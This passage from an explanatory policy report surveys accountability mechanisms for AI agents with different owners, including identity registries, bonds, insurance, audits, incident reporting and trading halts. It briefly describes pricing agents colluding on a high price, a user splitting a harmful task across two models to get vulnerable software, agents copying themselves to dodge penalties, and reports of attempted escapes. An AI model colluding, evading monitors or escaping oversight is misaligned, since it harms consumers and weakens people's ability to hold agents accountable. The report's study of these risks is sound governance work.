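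Nearly all of the improvement came from giving the offending agents a small program that blocked forbidden actions. Detecting violations or lowering the offenders' rewards made almost no difference by itself. A simple limit on every agent removed all violations, which suggests that when a harmful action is known in advance, blocking it may work better than tracing it. Both methods need someone who can alter every agent, and nobody can do that when the agents have different owners.

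The alarm could also miss the shops' high price. To detect collusion, Alqithami suggests measuring how much one agent's actions reveal about another's. This measure is zero when the actions never change, so agents that had settled on €120 and stayed there would look innocent, while honest sellers that all responded to a rise in wholesale costs would look suspicious. An authority would need to compare the shops' price with an estimate of the competitive price.

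### A trial with hidden causes

Tracing can support liability only if it works when the companies involved want to avoid blame. Researchers could test this by connecting several companies' agents in a simulated building or market and secretly causing accidents. Some accidents would come from a fault in one agent, others from individually harmless settings that combine to cause harm, as at the guesthouse, and a few would have no culprit. Each company would lose money if the auditor blamed its agent, so it would have a reason to hide or dispute evidence.

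The auditors would receive different evidence in different runs: the companies' ordinary logs, signed copies of every message, or a full record with permission to run the agents again. The researchers could then see how much each additional level of evidence improves accuracy and whether the extra disclosure is worth it. They should repeat some replays after the providers have updated their models, since a model can easily be replaced before a court case ends. To trace the cause of high prices, they should replace agents one at a time and run the market many times, because the result of a single run could be due to chance.

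The liability rule determines how accurate the tracing has to be. A negligence claim needs an accurate finding against a particular company. Under strict liability with joint and several liability, the claimant only needs to identify one agent that contributed, and mistakes about the others mostly change how much each company pays. Tracing could therefore become useful for dividing damages between companies before it is reliable enough to prove fault. Under either rule, the result to look for is a very low rate of false accusations in the runs where a rival controlled part of the evidence.

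## Which human accountability mechanisms can work for AI agents?

Once an auditor has traced a harm to an agent, someone still has to find the company behind it and make that company pay or change its behavior. People already use business registers, credit records, deposits, private courts and trading halts to deal with strangers. Most of these could work for AI agents if each agent had a lasting link to a person or company that can't easily take a new name. By late 2026, some companies and payment networks had built such links for agents in their own systems, but the open internet had no equivalent.

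### Why a lasting identity comes first

A business register gives customers and courts the name and address of a business that can be sued. It works only if the business can't easily abandon that name. Each large merchant ship has a number that stays with the hull for life, even if a new owner renames the ship or registers it in another country. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* draws on maritime governance and suggests unique IDs for AI systems. But an agent has no permanent part, like a hull, to attach an ID to. Its owner can replace its model, instructions and memory one after another, or start a hundred copies of it in a minute.

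In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick examined what happens when people can change their names for free. Traders have to be wary of every newcomer, who could be a cheat returning under a new name. Honest newcomers must then accept poor treatment until they have a record. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement produces much more cooperation as long as names are free.

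Suppose a selling agent earns €10 on an honest order and €50 if it takes the money and delivers nothing. Buyers give newcomers only small orders, which earn €2 and aren't worth cheating on. An agent that cheats and restarts as a newcomer gains €40 over honest trading, then earns €8 less on each small order. Five small orders cancel out the gain, but they also cost every honest newcomer €40.

Even this costly solution works less well for agents, because they can be copied. A human seller who starts again has to fill small orders in time that could have gone to better-paid work. An agent's owner can run the new identity alongside the old one, so each small order adds €2 instead of costing €8. The owner could build up a stock of trusted identities and use them for fraud one at a time. A trial period therefore deters an agent's owner only if each new identity costs something, or if others can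 see which identities share an owner.

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent ones. Gradient Institute reports that security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, an average of roughly 90 each. Most of those agents may have been harmless, but anyone who counted their votes or recommendations as independent opinions would have been badly misled.

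### What had been built by late 2026

IMDA, Singapore's communications regulator, recommends in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that organisations give each agent they deploy a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically. The organisation should link that identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and list all its agents in a central catalogue. It should also record whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular person. A link to a supervising agent is useful only if that agent is also linked to someone who can answer for it.

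Microsoft and Alibaba offer identity systems for a company's own agents. IMDA acknowledges that existing identity systems have gaps. These systems usually set permissions in advance and assume that each login belongs to one individual, so they work poorly for an agent that serves several users or creates other agents.

Payment networks have gone further because they already know their members and can set rules for them. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. According to Gradient Institute, it lets the shop, the shop's bank and the card issuer each see that an agent made the purchase.

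Outside such networks, the standards for digital credentials are mature, but agents have no widely trusted issuer. Gradient Institute compares this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing the certificates that secure web connections, free and automatically. Its service became nearly universal. An issuer for agents would also have to cancel credentials. Without a central provider, it can't reliably warn everyone who might check a cancelled credential, so current decentralised systems make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for an agent that runs for months.

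The US standards institute NIST is at an early stage in its work on agent standards. In February 2026 it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative that covers identity, security and agents' ability to work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents, and asked for comments by April. In August, Gradient Institute found that no standards body had yet taken on the job of establishing a trusted issuer.

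The most concrete design comes from Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), who describe the results of a workshop held that August. An agent's owner would register it with a third party and receive an identifier. Like a licence plate, the identifier would mean little to most people, but the registry could trace it to a legally responsible person or company. Before a deal, the other side could ignore the identifier, check that it is valid, or ask for parts of the agent's profile, which would list its underlying model, the tests it has been through, its permissions and whom it acts for. The registry would also have to track agents that split, merge or copy themselves, whether they last 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

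### Privacy, cost and the power of the registrar

A register of agents could reveal a lot about their owners. A company's suppliers might learn who else its purchasing agent had approached, and a government might learn what a citizen's agent had been reading. Hadfield and colleagues propose that a neutral third party hold the sensitive data and release it only through legal process after an agent has caused harm.

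Their design has a drawback, though. They propose "pairwise" identifiers, which in existing login systems means a different identifier for each counterparty. Two victims of the same agent then couldn't discover this by comparing identifiers, and only the registry could compile the agent's full record. Friedman and Resnick had suggested a compromise in which each person gets one free pseudonym per marketplace and can't replace it. Encryption keeps the issuer from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Everyone in the marketplace can see the pseudonym's full record, but nobody can link it to the holder's dealings elsewhere. For companies, this works only if setting up a shell company costs more than they could gain by cheating.

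Registration also takes time and money, which matters most to small firms and to people who run open-source agents on their own computers. Hadfield and colleagues reply that the requirements should rise with the stakes, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. An agent could ask for a price without identification but would have to show who authorised it before moving a large sum. Criminals won't register, but others can refuse to do large deals with unregistered agents. Refusing is fair only if registration is open to everyone, and Gradient Institute points out that self-hosted agents have no obvious issuer of credentials, since a commercial platform has no incentive to vouch for agents it doesn't control.

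The most serious objection to a register is that the registrar could shut out a rival's agents, charge high fees or watch who deals with whom. A right of appeal would limit this power, as would splitting the work among several registries under a common standard. But competing registries may try to attract customers by being lenient. This has happened in shipping, where owners can choose which country registers their ships, and some countries have attracted them with lax rules. Ports respond by inspecting ships from badly run registries more often. Marketplaces could likewise demand larger deposits from agents whose registry has a poor history.

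### Reputation and credit records

A credit bureau collects reports from many lenders, so a borrower who fails to repay one finds it harder to borrow from the rest. A good record can also raise the prices a seller gets. In an eBay experiment that Resnick and colleagues published in 2006, a seller got about 8% more for vintage postcards under an established name than for the same kinds of postcards under new names.

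Such a record is useful if it follows the right party, if people report honestly, and if others act on the reports. In experiments, language-model agents have used reputations poorly even when the records were accurate. According to Gradient Institute, language models also give too much weight to praise when they summarise what others have said about an agent. The institute found no working reputation system that both resisted false identities and corrected for this bias. Project NANDA at MIT is building a shared registry with scores for accuracy, timeliness and past incidents. The scores come from agents' reports about one another, and a group of agents could coordinate those reports.

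It is also unclear what an agent's record describes. A person's past conduct is a fair guide to future conduct because habits change slowly, but an agent's owner can switch to a cheaper model overnight and keep the agent's reputation. One answer is to keep one record of whether the owner pays its debts and another of how well the combination of model, tools and instructions works. The second record would start afresh after a major change to that combination. Neither record would stop an agent from behaving well for a year in order to cheat on one very large deal, so the size of a deal should depend on how much the agent's owner has to lose.

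### Merchant judges with no police

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled how merchants at medieval fairs could trust strangers from other cities. The merchants used private judges who had no power to seize goods or imprison anyone. The system works as follows:

1. Before a deal, each merchant pays the judge a small fee to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
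2. If the other merchant has one, the deal doesn't go ahead.
3. A merchant who asked first and then gets cheated can complain to the judge.
4. The judge hears the case and may order the cheat to pay damages.
5. If the cheat doesn't pay, the judge tells anyone who asks.

A merchant who loses a case pays the damages because refusing would end their career. Suppose a merchant earns 1 unit of profit at each fair after fees, and after each fair has a 90% chance of attending another. Their future trade is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 9 units, so it makes sense to pay damages of up to 9 units. If they could return under a new name for half a unit, they would pay at most half a unit in damages.

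One question to the judge is enough, so nobody needs to know a stranger's whole history. Only those who asked can complain, which gives everyone a reason to pay the fee that supports the judge. Agents could follow this procedure easily, since a query takes a fraction of a second and signed messages can serve as evidence. But the judge remains a weak point. Milgrom, North and Weingast considered judges who take bribes or threaten to list honest merchants, and a judge of agents could do the same.

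Gradient Institute recommends that companies name arbitrators, rules of evidence and cancellation periods before their agents start trading. In one example, a company allows its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then cuts the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller did nothing wrong and may already have set the servers aside. Without another arrangement, the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process, but a cancellation period would let it withdraw before the seller suffers a loss.

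### How large a bond must be

A bond is money that a party deposits in advance and loses if it cheats. Governments require bonds from some builders and travel companies. A bond can work even for a stranger with no track record, so it is a partial substitute for a lasting identity.

Let g be the gain from cheating, p the chance that someone detects and proves it, and B the bond. If a cheat keeps the gain even when caught, cheating doesn't pay when

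pB ≥ g, which means B ≥ g/p

Suppose a booking agent could gain €2,000 by selling hotel rooms that don't exist, and victims can prove the fraud in a quarter of cases. The bond must then be at least €8,000 to make the fraud unprofitable. If better records raise the chance of proof to 80%, €2,500 is enough.

The smaller bond also helps honest agents. Suppose an arbitrator wrongly takes the bond after 1% of honest deals, and each deal locks up the bond for 30 days, when the owner could otherwise earn 6% a year on the money. An €8,000 bond then costs an honest owner €119 per deal on average, made up of €80 from mistaken rulings and €39 in lost interest. If an honest deal earns €100, honest sellers lose money and leave the market. A €2,500 bond costs them only €37 per deal.

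A fast booking agent could also sell the same non-existent rooms to 50 customers before the first one complains, gaining €100,000 and losing at most its €8,000 deposit. The platform must therefore require a deposit for every open deal, €400,000 in this case, or limit how many deals an agent can have open at once. It must also count deals across all copies of an agent that share a deposit.

A bond deters only someone who wants the money back, so the agent's owner should pay it. Programs called smart contracts can hold a deposit and pay it out automatically. They can check whether a payment arrived, but not whether a hotel room was clean, so many disputes would still need a judge.

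### Insurance needs losses that don't all come at once

Insurance lets a victim collect even if the agent's owner has no money. An insurer can also make owners more careful by inspecting their agents, charging more for risky ones and leaving owners to pay the first part of each loss. To set prices, insurers need data on past losses and many risks that are mostly independent of each other.

AI agents are a poor fit for insurance because companies rarely publish their agents' failures, and a flaw in one popular model could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for 2026 that exclude claims involving generative AI. Some insurers instead see an opportunity in covering agents. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links insurance for agents to audits against its own standard,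 AIUC-1. An insurer that would have to pay for a failure has more reason to insist on a strict audit than an auditor who only collects a fee.

### What an auditor can and can't see

An independent audit works among people when the auditor can see what matters, has no reason to please the client, and examines something that won't change much before the next visit. Auditors often do have a reason to please the client, because the client chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy with factories in Gujarat, India. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The same rules could apply to auditors of AI agents.

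The other conditions are harder to meet. A provider can update its model the day after an audit, and the agents that model interacts with also change. Gradient Institute notes that one successful attempt proves an agent can do something, but no finite number of tests proves that it can't, especially if its owner wants to hide the ability.

Audits of single agents also miss what agents do in combination. In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, a user deliberately divided a harmful task between two models. The models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when used together and in under 3% when used separately. This is better evidence that separate tests miss some forms of misuse than that ordinary agents will cause harm by accident when they meet, though Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites it as a failure that came only from interaction.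 Gradient Institute proposes joint tests in a shared environment, which would need agents from several companies to take part.

An outsider with no right to inspect an agent depends on what its developer publishes. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) documented 67 agent systems and found fairly detailed information about features and uses, but very little about safety evaluations and guardrails. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents in more depth, and most of their developers still shared little about safety. The agent profiles that Hadfield and colleagues propose would have the same gaps unless registries or large customers insisted on the information.

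### Incident reports, as in aviation

American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially since 1976. The reports go to NASA, which removes the names and has no power to punish anyone. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. This gives people a reason to report problems that nobody else noticed.

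An agent can log every near miss without fear of punishment, but its owner decides whether anyone else sees the log. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database mostly contain failures that had already made the news. Gradient Institute says there is no collection of the less dramatic failures that companies find and fix internally. Following the aviation model would mean giving companies some protection from regulators' penalties in return for prompt reports, while victims would keep their right to sue.

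Reports about incidents involving several companies' agents also have to reach the same place. Nugteren explains that under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. Each provider describes only what it recorded in its own logs. If the three companies behind the guesthouse accident each filed a report, one company might mention a delegated task, another an open valve and the third a routine heating cycle. A shared reference number for each chain of tasks would let an investigator connect the three reports.

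Hadfield and colleagues suggest a broader form of reporting, in which AI companies would publish a "model deployment card", perhaps every quarter, with figures on misuse, cheating, attempted escapes and attempts at collusion among agents. They expect other companies to follow once one has published. But companies that report honestly might look worse than those that don't, so the figures would need outside checks.

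### Trading halts

American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, trading ends for the day. The pause gives people time to find out what is happening. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped wipe out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, though no individual system had malfunctioned. Share-index futures began to recover after their exchange paused trading in them for five seconds.

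A halt is the mechanism that carries over most easily to agents with different owners, provided somebody can stop the whole market. It works regardless of who caused the problem, whether anyone meant to, and whether penalties would deter the agents involved. Gradient Institute gives the example of shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest energy supplier. The supplier then raises its price, and the agents all move to the next one. A marketplace could slow or pause the switching.

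Gradient Institute would keep some triggers for a halt secret so that agents can't exploit them, whereas stock exchanges publish theirs. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a marketplace halted trading for a good reason or to protect itself. A halt can also do harm if agents are controlling something that must keep running, like a hospital's supply of medicines, so those systems need a safe fallback.

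No single operator can stop a failure that spreads across several marketplaces, and Gradient Institute says it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried. Halts are also designed for sudden changes, so the three hardware shops' high price could last for years without triggering one.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Do agents with different owners meet the condition? | State in late 2026 |
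|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Names that are hard to abandon | Only if linked to an owner | Company systems and payment networks; no trusted issuer for the open internet |
| Reputation | One lasting record and honest reports | Rarely, because of copies, false reports and changed models | Early registries |
| Bonds | A depositor who wants the money back | Yes, through the owner | Technically possible; size and proof are the difficulties |
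| Insurance | Loss data and mostly independent risks | Poorly | A few specialised policies; some standard policies exclude AI |
| Merchant arbitration | A wish to keep trading under the same name | Only if linked to an owner | Ordinary marketplace dispute processes |
| Independent audit | Access, independence and a stable subject | Partly; joint behaviour is the main gap | Voluntary standards and little disclosure |
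| Incident reporting | A reason to report and one place to combine reports | Agents can log, but owners may stay silent | Public databases and divided EU reporting |
| Trading halts | Someone able to stop the whole market | Yes on one platform, no across platforms | Established on stock exchanges; none across agent platforms |

### Ostrom's principles when members can copy themselves

These mechanisms work best in combination. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom identified eight principles common to communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations without destroying them. Suppose ten companies' agents share a weather data service that can answer a fixed number of requests a day. If every agent takes as much as it can, the day's requests will run out by noon.

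1. *Clear boundaries on who may use the resource.* A list of permitted agents is useless if each can create copies. The principle survives if the members are the ten companies, and every request counts against one of them.

2. *Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in line with benefits.* This survives almost unchanged. In the Swiss village of Törbel, farmers could send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed in winter. That tied each farmer's share to something they couldn't multiply at will, and a paid quota for each company would do the same.

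3. *A say in the rules for those affected by them.* This survives if each company has one vote, however many agents it runs.

4. *Monitoring by the users or by people who answer to them.* Counting requests is easier than counting cows, and copies can be useful here because monitors are cheap. But Ostrom's monitors often watched their neighbours because they would suffer if the resource failed. An agent with nothing at stake has no such reason, so the companies must make sure that somebody checks the results.

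5. *Penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences.* This suffers most from copying, since every new copy is a first offender. It survives if offences follow the company. A slower connection can be the first penalty, because it limits the damage whether or not the agent responds to it.

6. *Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes.* This survives and may even improve, because agents can submit their evidence at once. The decision has to bind the companies.

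7. *Freedom from outside authorities that would overturn the group's rules.* This applies to the companies rather than their agents. It has to have limits when the members are competitors, since a group that may set quotas for weather data could try to set prices too.

8. *Smaller groups nested within larger ones.* Copying doesn't affect this much. A company can control its own agents, a platform can control the dealings among its members, and a wider body can connect the platforms. For AI agents, the wider body is mostly missing.

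### Who should build the missing parts?

Gradient Institute's framework for the Australian government matches each control to whoever can apply it. A company should limit its own agents' tools and require approval for important decisions. Companies that trade regularly can agree on common identities, signed logs and joint tests. In an open environment, a company can either confine its agent to a narrow task or have it deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards. Either way, it should assume that a stranger's agent may be hostile. The institute identifies the gaps that no company can fill, but deliberately doesn't recommend particular laws.

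The memo by the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution calls for action in five areas: identifying agents, testing them together, monitoring them continuously, reporting incidents, and giving companies incentives through liability, insurance and purchasing standards. It also recommends automatic containment, because software failures can spread faster than people can react to stop them.

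IMDA places most of the responsibility on the organisation that deploys an agent, reasoning that people and organisations stay accountable however independently the agent acts. It recommends that the deployer give the agent only the access it needs, require human approval for irreversible actions and settle responsibilities with suppliers by contract. It also recommends auditing the approvals, since people tend to stop checking a system that has been reliable. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists traceable identity, auditability and multi-agent stability among its principles for managing agents.

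IMDA's approach suits harms that a deployer wants to avoid, such as a deleted database. IMDA also lists rising prices among rival companies' agents as a risk, but its approach suits the three shops less well, because most of its controls depend on a deployer that has a reason to use them and each shopkeeper profits from the high price. Gradient Institute says the marketplace should require the controls and watch prices across all its sellers. That doesn't help if the marketplace also earns more when prices are high, for example because it takes a percentage of each sale.

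The proposals also differ on whether industry can create a general identity system by itself. Hadfield and colleagues think it could begin with existing standards, without a new law or government body. Gradient Institute is more doubtful, and suggests that a government-funded standards body may be best placed to organise it. Both could be right about different parts of the market. Card networks and large marketplaces lose money to fraud, so they have a reason to identify the agents that use them. Nobody has a similar reason to pay to identify a hobbyist's agent on the open internet, so public money is most likely to be needed there.
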